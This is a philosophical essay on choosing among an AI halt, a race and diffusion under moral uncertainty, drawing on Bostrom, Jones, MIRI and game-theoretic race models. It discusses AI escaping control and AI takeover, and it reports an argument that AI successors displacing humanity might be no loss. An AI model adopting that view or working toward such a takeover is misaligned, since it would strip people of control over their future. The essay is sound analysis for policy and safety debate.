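# Choosing an AI transition plan when you are unsure which values are right

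## The planner's choice and the kinds of uncertainty in it

An AI transition plan is a strategy for getting from today's AI to a world where either superintelligence exists or people have decided not to build it. Superintelligence means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. A "planner" here is any government, funder, laboratory or individual that chooses or backs such a plan.

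A planner is choosing among three plans. A halt is an enforced, open-ended ban on building more capable general AI. In a race, one state or bloc tries to reach superintelligence first and uses its lead to manage the risks. Diffusion means spreading capability and defensive technology widely, so that no single actor dominates. The planner may be unsure which of these would work, and may also be unsure how much future generations count or whether a government may put its own citizens first. Philosophers call this second kind of uncertainty moral uncertainty, and no forecast of AI progress will settle it.

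### The three plans

The best-known case for a halt comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's companion website, has each state promise not to build superintelligence "by any means". It advises against smaller first steps on the grounds that the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand".

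MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a closely related agreement gives the measures. It measures training in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Inspectors would monitor any training run above 10²² operations, and states would forbid any above 10²⁴, which is less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Owners of chip clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) would have to move them into monitored facilities. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Signatories could use sanctions against a state or group that tries to build superintelligence anyway and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military strikes.

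Supporters of a halt disagree about how it should end. The campaign group PauseAI wants one "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, though Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay.

The United States government has adopted a version of the race. The White House's *AI Action Plan*, released on 23 July 2025, describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Its rationale is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. President Trump's preamble, quoted in Computer Weekly, calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. A year later, Representative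 Brian Babin made the same case in an opinion piece, *Trump sees the China threat* (2026), which describes a race against China that depends on "smart policy, not government control".

These statements are about dominance in AI generally. As a plan for superintelligence, the race needs a further step, from having the lead to using it safely. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, comes closer to addressing that step. According to a critic, Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argues that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and warns in the same essay that AI could escape human control. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he doubts the rest of the argument. He asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks why we should assume that the leading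 country will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances.

The usual reference for diffusion is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who calls his programme defensive acceleration. He wants private developers, with little central coordination, to speed up the technologies that make a society harder to attack. Others who favour diffusion give governments and leading companies a larger role. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and long-run risk, emphasizes AI systems that strengthen checks and balances and help officials decide well, along with better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. These plans try to delay the spread of dangerous capability rather than prevent it permanently, so that defences can be built after careful developers have it and before careless or hostile ones do. If attack turns out to take far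 fewer resources than defence, the delay may never be long enough.

Mixtures are possible too, such as Bostrom's late pause, a quick advance to human-level or stronger AI with a stop before full deployment.

### Uncertainty about facts, uncertainty about values

Much of the disagreement between these camps is factual. They dispute how hard it is to get an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend (alignment), how soon superintelligence will become possible, and how likely rival states are to cooperate. Each of these affects how the plans compare. If present training methods are enough for alignment and superintelligence is decades away, diffusion looks good, since most of the powerful systems in circulation would be trustworthy and defenders would have time to work. If superintelligence is a few years off and the great powers will not strike a deal, the race looks better, because no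 treaty would be ready in time. If alignment is close to impossible, winning the race is worthless and only a halt helps.

Planners can argue about such things with evidence, though the evidence is often poor. Critics of the halt and MIRI, for instance, make different predictions about political will. The critics say that states lack the will for a halt. MIRI answers that this is true of many policies until support suddenly appears, and that a near miss with a dangerous system could change minds fast.

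A planner who could predict every outcome might still be morally uncertain. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, describe a government that is deciding whether to tax carbon emissions and knows everything the tax would do. It would make people alive now somewhat poorer and people in the future better off. The ministers still don't know what they ought to do, because they don't know how to weigh one group against the other. Moral uncertainty also matters wherever someone exposes other people to danger, but according to van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, the literature on acceptable risk has neglected it.

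Figures from Bostrom's paper make the point for AI. Take two planners who agree on every probability. Both think that people now alive have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it if all goes well, because medicine would then hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Both put the risk that a launch today kills everyone at 20 per cent. Both expect a century-long halt to cut that risk to 2 per cent and to bring no other danger of extinction. (The two risks and the century are illustrative, not estimates.)

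The first planner counts only people who are alive now. She launches, because a launch gives each of them 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years, compared with 40 under a halt that will outlast nearly all of them. If she had to choose between launching now and never launching, she would launch at any risk x for which (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means any risk below about 97 per cent. The second planner counts everyone who might ever live. He halts, because a century is a short wait to him and it cuts the chance of losing the entire human future from 20 per cent to 2 per cent.

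The two planners have no remaining factual disagreement. Bostrom's paper uses the first planner's standard and leaves the second planner's wider standard for later work. He notes his earlier result that even very long delays can be best by the wider standard if they lower the risk of extinction.

### Credence, choiceworthiness and four views

Real planners are seldom as clear-cut as those two. Someone may find the second planner's reasoning more convincing but still suspect that the first is right. This person might have a credence of 0.6 in the second planner's view and 0.4 in the first's, where credence is the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a view is right. Nobody has to know these numbers exactly. MacAskill and Ord use exact credences for convenience and believe that a version of their account would work with imprecise ones.

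Choiceworthiness is how strongly a given moral view favours an option. A view may only rank the options, for example halt above diffusion and diffusion above race. It may also give the distances between them, so that halt is slightly better than diffusion but diffusion is much better than race. Comparing these distances across views requires a further, contested assumption.

For views that judge a plan by its results, the factual probabilities go inside the score. The philosopher Brian Hedden sets this out (Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*). Let P(Oⱼ | A) be the probability that plan A leads to outcome Oⱼ, and Vᵢ(Oⱼ) the value of that outcome on view i. The expected moral value of the plan on that view is then

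EMVᵢ(A) = Σⱼ P(Oⱼ | A) × Vᵢ(Oⱼ).

The two planners above shared every P and differed in V.

Four views cover most of the value disagreement about AI plans:

- On the longtermist view, what matters most is the value of the whole long-run future, including people not yet conceived.
- On the person-affecting view, what matters is how people fare who exist now or will exist whatever we choose.
- On the partialist view, one may or must give extra weight to one's own family, nation or species.
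- On the libertarian view, individual rights limit what anyone may do to people, even for good ends.

Treating these four views as rivals is a simplification, because a person can combine them. Someone can care only about existing people, and most about compatriots, or can be a longtermist who accepts the libertarian's limits. MacAskill and Ord allow for this, because the "theories" in their framework can be single moral considerations as well as complete systems. A planner who treats the four as rivals, with credences that add up to 1, has to decide how to count the mixed positions.

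### Should moral uncertainty affect the choice at all?

Several philosophers think that the planner's moral credences don't affect what she ought to do. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) argues against what she calls Uncertaintism, the view that what a person ought to do depends on her moral credences as well as her factual ones. If Uncertaintism is true, she argues, then someone who is certain of a false moral view ought to act on it, and so isn't to blame for doing so. But holding a false moral view doesn't excuse acting on it, so Uncertaintism is false. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, that a false moral view is no excuse, which Harman says she will make plausible rather than prove.

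One of Harman's cases concerns Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to some speeches, he has a 10 per cent credence that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. Under Uncertaintism, he should break his promise if the wrong is grave enough. Harman thinks he clearly should teach her, and that his daughter could fairly resent a refusal. On Harman's own view, Actualism, what a person should do depends on their factual beliefs and on which morality is actually correct, but usually not on their moral beliefs. On this account, a planner's having some credence that foreigners' deaths hardly matter would not justify giving those deaths less weight.

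*Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014) compares a risk about facts with a risk about morality. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that is almost certainly sweetener but might be arsenic. Using it would be wrong. Martha, who has studied the arguments and is almost certain that eating meat is permissible, orders steak. Weatherson denies that she too is being reckless, though many people feel she is. Avoiding the steak merely because eating it might be wrong would require her to care about doing right as such, whatever that turns out to be. Weatherson calls this motive "moral fetishism", a term he takes from the philosopher Michael Smith. He thinks good people care instead about particular things, like honesty or the welfare of their friends.

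Weatherson adds that he is not arguing about public policy, because Martha has a morally safe option, the tofu, while a legislator deciding whether to ban meat has none. A ban would interfere with people's liberty, and may do so without sufficient reason. The AI planner has no safe option either. A halt may require strikes on another country's data centres, a race may put enormous power in one government's hands, and diffusion may arm people who should not be armed. So the planner could not choose a plan by playing it safe, even if Weatherson were wrong about Martha. His broader thesis, that what people should do does not depend on what they think they should do, would still apply to the planner.

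Hedden's doubts are more tentative. He separates three senses of "ought". The objective sense depends on how the world is, the subjective sense on what the agent believes about the facts, and the "super-subjective" sense on her moral uncertainty as well. We need the subjective sense because we often cannot know the facts. Someone who gives a friend rat poison, with good reason to think it is a painkiller, does what she subjectively ought to do. Hedden suggests that we have no similar need for the super-subjective sense. If basic moral truths can be known by reflection alone, anyone can in principle work them out, so an uncertain agent has reason to think harder and does not need a theory of hedging.

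The defenders reply with cases of their own. MacAskill and Ord imagine Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she isn't sure. The risotto is better on one view she takes seriously and worse on none, so choosing the foie gras seems to be a mistake of some kind, even if animals in fact don't matter. MacAskill and Ord also argue that "do what is actually right" is useless advice to someone who can't tell what is right, just as "give the drug that will cure him" is useless to a doctor who doesn't know which disease her patient has.

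They reply to Harman and Weatherson in particular that the "ought" in question is a rational one, about choosing sensibly given one's beliefs, and that an objection to a moral "ought" risks attacking a straw man. Harman had anticipated some of this. She observes that the case for caution seems just as compelling for a man who doesn't care about morality at all, which is hard to explain if caution is only a sensible way of pursuing one's moral aims.

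Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, gives the most developed answer. A person who wants to do what she has most reason to do, but doesn't know what that is, can only make her best try at it. She can't use actualism to work out what her best try would be, because it leaves her as uncertain as she was. Sepielli also ties rightness to how likely a moral claim is, rather than how strongly the agent believes it. The father's 10 per cent confidence in the claim about women's proper role therefore doesn't affect what is right for him to do, because the claim's probability is "zero or thereabouts".

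That deals with Bob's case, but Sepielli grants that in calling the probability zero he is expressing his own credences, and another person may sincerely express different ones. The modest lesson for a planner is that a credence of 0.3 in the partialist view should be a considered judgement, open to challenge, about how likely the view is to be right, rather than a report of how patriotic the planner feels.

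The dispute is still open. It depends partly on whether a false moral view can ever excuse someone who acts on it, and partly on whether the "ought" of moral hedging is rational, moral or of some third kind. Hedden's point about reflection seems weakest when a planner faces a deadline. He concedes that someone who must act now may have to decide first and deliberate later, but he offers no rule for making that decision. If Harman is right, the planner's task is to find the true view and follow it, and a government would weigh the other views only for political reasons, because its citizens hold them. Anyone who uses a rule for combining the views agrees with Sepielli that a planner who cannot tell which view is true can still choose well or badly.

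## How longtermist and person-affecting values rank the plans

The planner who counted everyone who might ever live was content to wait a century, though the two planners agreed on every probability. That planner's reasoning goes back to Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström places it among the founding works of longtermism.

### Why delay costs a longtermist so little

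The argument starts by calculating how many lives would be lost through delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, a civilization spread across it would hold 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay in settling it would then mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If people could live as digital minds on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be nearer 10²⁹ lives a second. Anyone who gives moral weight to possible people would seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

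That changes once we include the risk that an existential catastrophe prevents this future. Suppose the stars stay usable for T years and the civilization produces the same value in each. A delay of d years loses d/T of the total value, while cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point gains about 0.01 of it. The loss and gain are equal when d = 0.01 × T. Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth a delay of ten million years.

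Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years", and the arithmetic is correct. If the risk falls from 20 to 19 per cent, the break-even delay is about 12 million years. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point. Any delay we could bring about would last years or decades, so a longtermist can rank the plans almost entirely by how likely they are to avoid an existential catastrophe, and ignore the dates.

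This conclusion assumes that a good life counts for as much in a crowded universe as in an empty one, and that a later life counts for as much as an earlier one. It still holds if we loosen both assumptions somewhat, but not if we discount future value at a constant annual rate. At 1 per cent a year, each year of delay reduces total future value by about 1 per cent, roughly ten million times the loss without discounting.

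### What a halt has to achieve

An existential catastrophe is an event that wipes out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. A permanent ban on superintelligence might therefore be an existential catastrophe, if people need superintelligence to reach most of that potential. The argument supports a delay that eventually ends.

A halt also leaves the world exposed to other threats that could destroy it in the meantime, such as engineered pandemics or a war over enforcement. Suppose the risk from AI is 20 per cent today and 2 per cent after a century, as in the earlier illustration, and let b be the chance that something else ends civilization during that century. The halt is better if (1 − b) × 0.98 is greater than 0.80, which means b must be below about 18 per cent. This is a wide margin, but it would be narrower if secret projects evaded the treaty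 and kept the risk from AI well above 2 per cent.

### Would AI successors be a loss?

So far we have assumed that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value behind. That is right for an asteroid that sterilizes the planet, but AI systems able to kill or displace everyone might go on to settle the galaxy themselves. If their lives are worth something, an AI takeover destroys much less value than the asteroid does. Members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, debated an objection along these lines in 2025.

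The objection's proponent compares an AI takeover with the ordinary turnover of generations, in which everyone alive dies and leaves the world to people with somewhat different values. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to all sentient beings has no basic reason to prefer biological successors. The proponent accepts that human extinction would be terrible for the people killed, and that a consistent utilitarian case for delay is possible. But that case must also assume that the AIs would not be conscious, or that they would pursue less valuable ends than humans would, and supporters of delay seldom argue for either assumption. The proponent thinks that, without evidence either way, we should suspend judgement about the far future and decide by the effects on people alive now.

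Let v be the value of a future run by AI successors, as a fraction of the value of one that people steer. With the same illustrative risks, launching now is worth 0.8 + 0.2v and launching after the halt is worth 0.98 + 0.02v, so the halt gains 0.18 × (1 − v). At v = 0 this is 18 per cent of the future. At v = 0.9 it is 1.8 per cent, which is still enough to justify waiting millions of years. However, the added risk from other dangers that would cancel the gain also falls, from about 18 per cent to 1.8 per cent, and a century of pandemics and wars could easily add that much. The halt gains nothing at v = 1 and does harm above that.

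Supporters of delay had several replies:

- **Shared values.** There is no neutral standpoint from which to score the future. We judge by human values, and our children inherit our genes and culture, while AI systems may share far less with us. (The proponent answered that real AI systems will be products of human data and training, not minds drawn at random.)
- **An empty future.** A takeover might leave a universe full of pointless machinery, with little or no conscious experience in it.
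- **Poor selection.** A system that seizes power by force is probably a bad sample of the successors we could have. A society that took its time could choose better ones.
- **Time to find out.** People could use a delay to study whether AI systems are conscious and what they want, whereas a takeover may be impossible to undo.

The first reply is weak for an impartial longtermist, because it comes close to the claim that our values deserve priority because they are ours. The last two are much stronger, since they give even someone who would welcome AI successors a reason to wait. The proponent answered that delay mainly makes AI serve human interests, which might lock in a future that is worse by impartial standards. That could happen, but the claim needs its own argument, as does the premise about worthless successors.

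A longtermist who wants to put the halt first therefore needs to accept roughly the following:

- The value of the future grows with the number of good lives in it, and later lives don't count for much less.
- A halt lowers the total risk of existential catastrophe, from all sources, by more than a race or diffusion would.
- The halt ends once superintelligence is safe enough, or else humanity can achieve most of its potential without it.
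- A future taken over by AI would be worth less, in expectation, than one that people steer.

Someone who rejects the second of these may be just as much a longtermist and still prefer another plan. If she expects a treaty to leave the field to the most reckless developers, she might back a race led by somebody careful. If she fears that the winner of a race would set up a permanent dictatorship, which is also an existential catastrophe by the definition above, diffusion may look safest. (Whether stakes this large should outweigh every other moral view is a separate problem, which comes up later.)

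### Launch now or never

A planner with person-affecting values does not count the trillions of possible lives. Extinction is still very bad on this view because it would kill everyone alive, but old age would eventually kill them too. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". His 2026 paper works out when building it would lengthen the lives of people who already exist.

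Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. With a constant death rate, remaining life expectancy is one divided by that rate. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after, and x the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Never launching gives each person q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years. Launching now gives (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better when

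x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

With 40 years of remaining life against 1,400 (a death rate of about 0.07 per cent a year) and no change in quality, this gives the limit of about 97 per cent from the previous section. Bostrom also works out the limit for a superintelligence that adds only 20 years:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
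|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

So the limit depends heavily on a medical forecast. One commenter on the paper objected that it also depends on who gets the medicine. If only a tenth of people received the 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, the average would be 176 years and the limit would drop to 77 per cent. This matters for comparing a race with diffusion, because a country that won the race might not share the medicine.

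### How long to wait

Few planners have to choose between now and never. Bostrom's timing model lets the risk fall as safety research advances, while people go on dying at the rate m₀. Let P be the risk at a given moment and k the rate at which research shrinks it. Waiting a little longer cuts the risk by k × P a year, but a fraction m₀ of the population dies each year before it can benefit. Setting the gain equal to the loss, the best moment to launch is when P has fallen to

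(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

If the risk is already lower than that, waiting loses more life than it saves. The waits in the next table are Bostrom's, and the launch points are calculated from the formula.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 13.8 years |
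| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch, for different reasons. When research barely reduces the risk, waiting buys almost nothing and people die for it. When research is very fast, the planner holds out for a much lower risk but gets there in a year or two. The long waits lie between these, and they get longer the higher the risk is at the start. (The published table has a slip at a starting risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year. It gives a wait of 14.3 years. A commenter who rebuilt the model got 31.4, and the formula agrees.)

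The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives 40 years of remaining life, but only about 68 million people, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population, will die each year over the next decade. With 0.8 per cent in the formula, the 8-month wait in the table becomes almost 11 years. That is too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the wait would still be years rather than months.

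Even at the lower death rate, someone with person-affecting values needs a much larger cut in risk to justify delay than a longtermist does. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. In expectation, it would save about 82 million of the people now alive from being killed by AI. But about 680 million people would die of other causes during the pause, and a superintelligence might have saved many of them. If it could have saved them all, a year of delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile on person-affecting values, which is around eight million times the reduction a longtermist would require.

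### Discounting and diminishing returns

If a planner values benefits less the further off they are, the case for hurrying weakens, because most of the 1,400 years are centuries away. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 40 years of expected life are worth about 18 years today, and 1,400 are worth only about 33. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. In Bostrom's tables, the 8-month wait grows to 2.6 years. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the best plan changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

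The prospect of better lives after the launch, by contrast, favors launching sooner. If life would be twice as good, the 29-year wait disappears again. If the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because a planner who gives less weight to later years wants the better life to start early.

Each extra year of life may also be worth less to a person than the one before. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot, though the flip leaves their life expectancy unchanged. When Bostrom adds this diminishing value to the model and keeps the 3 per cent discount rate and the doubled quality of life, the planner who faced a 50 per cent risk and slow progress waits 4.4 years instead of launching at once. But the planner still tolerates high risk. If the risk starts at 80 per cent and progress is 1 per cent a year, the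 planner launches after 32 years, when the risk is still 58 per cent.

People alive today also have different interests. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a planner who gives priority to the worst off should launch earlier. A planner who thinks that life beyond about 70 adds little should launch much later, because the young would risk a normal lifespan for years of little value. Bostrom rejects this last position, arguing that extra years seem unattractive today mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness.

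### Growth against risk

The economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about prosperity in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his model, a planner chooses how long to run an AI technology that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone in any given year. The answer depends mostly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists measure with γ (gamma).

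At γ = 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. A planner with this utility function accepts a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in return for a 50-fold rise in consumption, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. But if the risk from AI doubles, the same planner never accepts it.

At γ = 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling, so no amount of consumption can make up for a large risk of death. In slides from November, Jones (2025) finds that planners with γ in this range would accept at most a 2 per cent risk. Jones explains that people who are already rich gain little from consuming more and need more years to enjoy what they have.

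If AI would also cure diseases, there is much less reason for caution. With γ = 3 and a halving of death rates, the acceptable risk in the slides is about 25 per cent. To someone who only wants to stay alive, dying of cancer is as bad as dying from AI, so only the total risk of death matters. Bostrom likewise finds that the person-affecting case for launching rests mainly on longer life and much less on wealth.

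Jones's basic model leaves out safety progress, which could be a reason to wait. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds it, along with economic growth that doesn't come from AI. In August 2025 Houlden corrected a coding error that had produced a locally best answer rather than the best one overall. In the corrected version, the planner should pause before using AI for some settings of the model.

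### What this means for the three plans

On Bostrom's assumptions, an open-ended halt is a poor plan for existing people, because most of them would die before it ended. It beats an early launch if the risk is extreme and barely falling, if the planner discounts the future heavily, or if superintelligence would add little to lifespans. A halt also does better if people can extend their lives without superintelligence. MIRI's draft agreement leaves medical AI legal. If medical AI raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years (a purely illustrative assumption), the best wait would be about 16 years rather than 8 months, given a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to go slower.

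His models can't rank a race against diffusion, since they contain only a date and a probability of disaster. A person-affecting planner prefers whichever gets a safe and widely shared superintelligence to people sooner. In more detailed versions of the model, the late pause is often best.

### Objections to the person-affecting models

Many readers thought that the models leave out most of what existing people want. In a comment on Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. He left people's wish for the world not to end to a separate analysis of existential risk, which seems a large thing to set aside. If existing people want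 humanity to continue, then extinction frustrates their wishes too, and a person-affecting view that counts wishes as well as years of life should include that wish.

Häggström makes a similar complaint. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Overruling people because they misunderstand their own interests would be a kind of paternalism. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched. Consent affects who may act on the ranking more than it affects the ranking itself, and a planner with libertarian sympathies will give it more weight.

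Another problem is that, under any of the plans, many children will be born before anyone can launch a superintelligence. A planner who counts everyone who will exist whatever we choose has to include them. They have more years left than the average person alive today, so they can wait longer. For a newborn with a life expectancy of 73 years, the formula gives a wait of nearly six years instead of 8 months.

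Oliver Habryka, another commenter, rejected the whole approach. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. Bostrom answered that governments already act on narrower values, since they spend far more on their current citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate. Governments may do this, but that doesn't show they are right to.

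In Bostrom's model, x can be either the chance that everyone dies or the expected share of people who die. One commenter objected that the model therefore treats a 97 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to the killing, and anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the extinction risk is even worse. Bostrom replied that the model shows when a launch raises life expectancy but doesn't show that the risk is acceptable.

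He says he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'", an imagined assembly that represents different moral views. He also thinks it is worth knowing what the stance would recommend.

The caucus's vote is sensitive to small changes, though. The commenter who rebuilt the timing model asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the launch moves from 8 months away to 11 years away. People alive today can expect 1,008 years of life instead of 1,120, and the risk of extinction at launch drops from about 19 to 6 per cent. A planner with mainly person-affecting values who also cares a little about future generations would wait far longer than Bostrom's main tables suggest.

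## How partialist and libertarian values rank the plans

Longtermist and person-affecting planners disagree about which people count, but both give a stranger the same weight as a daughter or a compatriot. Partialists give more weight to people close to them, while libertarians object more to what a plan does to people than to how it weighs them. Each label covers people who would choose opposite plans, so a planner who gives partialism a credence of 0.3 still has to decide which kind of partialism she means.

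In *The ethical credentials of partiality*, Cottingham argues that a morality with openly partial principles can still support respect and concern for everyone. He adds that impartiality doesn't guarantee such respect, since an impartial spectator who only wanted to maximize welfare might decide to enslave or eliminate some people. So a partialist planner may limit what she would do to foreigners to win a race. Her ranking of the plans depends mostly on whom she counts as her own people.

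### Family and friends

Someone who cares most about a few people has the same two concerns as the person-affecting planner, earlier medicine and the risk of death. But she applies them to particular people, whose ages may decide which plan she prefers. In the 2025 effective altruism debate, a participant in their mid-twenties said that slowing AI down was very good for them personally. Their opponent asked whether they had any old relatives they cared about. An American man of 25 has about a 4 per cent chance of dying before he is 45, so a 20-year pause is worth it for him if it cuts the risk of death at launch from 20 per cent to below about 16. If his grandmother will almost certainly die within those 20 years, no cut in that risk would make the pause worth it for her.

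A partialist planner with old or ill relatives prefers the race or diffusion, whichever would get them treatment sooner, and ranks an open-ended halt last. If she cares most about her children, and the risk is high but falling, she should prefer a pause.

### One's own nation

The national case for a race is that countries with a large technological lead tend to dominate in other ways too. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, describes such dominance as the default ambition of many American leaders. They usually cite Britain, which industrialized early and then spread its law, language and institutions around the world. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued similarly against a moratorium, saying it would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

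Drexel himself doubts that either country will get a decisive lead, because Chinese laboratories trail American ones by only months. Even America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years. He also thinks arms control can serve a country's own interests. Limits on the number of nuclear weapons, for example, let the United States pursue better ones at lower cost. But the agreements he has in mind are narrower than a ban on superintelligence.

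*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger national case for stopping. It models two states that each choose to race or pause. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it raced, and no chance if it paused to make the system safe. Losing control is a catastrophe for both states. However, a state that races against a pausing rival is more likely to win.

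A safe victory is worth 1 to a state, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner takes everything, W is 1, so defeat is worth 0 and catastrophe is C times as far below defeat as defeat is below victory. The following payoffs, calculated from the model's formulas, are for one of two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest.

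| What the two states do | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| This state pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |

At C = 1, racing is better for each state whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a moratorium have in mind. At C = 3, a state should pause if it trusts its rival to pause, and race if it doesn't. Diplomacy and inspections could therefore determine whether the states pause or race.

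In general, a state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

C > W × L × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) / (1 − s) − 1.

Here L is the state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice, s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control, set at 85 per cent, and B measures how much speed a racer gains by taking fewer precautions. For two equal states, the threshold is about 1.6. It falls to 0.8 if the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1. Once C passes about 8.9, each state should pause even if the other races.

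Unequal states may disagree about when to pause. Suppose the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The leader should pause, whatever its rival does, once C is above about 1, but the laggard should keep racing until C reaches about 3.7. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

*The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, contrasts building superintelligence with the Manhattan Project. The atomic bomb mainly endangered its target, whereas a superintelligence that escapes control endangers the country that built it. A patriot who thinks losing her country altogether is far worse than coming second therefore has a reason to want a mutual pause. One who thinks foreign domination is nearly as bad as extinction has a low C and should race.

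The model gives less support to an open-ended halt than to a temporary pause, because one state still wins, without risk, after both pause, whereas nobody wins under a halt. The model has only two states and a single round, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain. They argue that governments are taking the loss of control more seriously, though they accept that competition still dominates. Most of their evidence for this shift dates from 2023 and 2024, before the White House embraced the AI race.

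Racing looks better than it is when some of its risks are left out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticizes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and a prominent advocate of an American lead, for seeming to assume that China would not start a preventive war. It also notes that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. A partialist who cares about her compatriots rather than her state's rank should not count that outcome as a victory.

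A national partialist puts the race first if she expects her country to win, keep control of its AI and avoid a war. She then probably puts diffusion last, because it gives away her country's lead, whereas a verified halt also stops the rival. If she thinks the race will probably ruin her country and the rival will keep an agreement, she puts the halt first and the race last. Most countries have no prospect of winning, so their partialists have little reason to want a race.

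### Humanity as a species

People can also be partial to humanity. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this in a lecture, *The Human Prejudice*, and Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends him against critics who think that favouring human beings as such resembles racism. They think something like rationality or the capacity to suffer should count instead. Williams asks why those properties should count. He argues that if they count because they matter to us, being human counts for the same reason, and that they can't matter from the universe's point of view because the universe doesn't have one.

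Williams then imagines that aliens, smarter and better than we are, conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thinks resisting them would make sense as loyalty to our species, much as a people might resist absorption by another culture. The same reasoning applies to AI. If AI successors would have a future as valuable as ours, an impartial longtermist no longer has the argument for a halt, but someone loyal to humanity can accept this and still refuse to be replaced.

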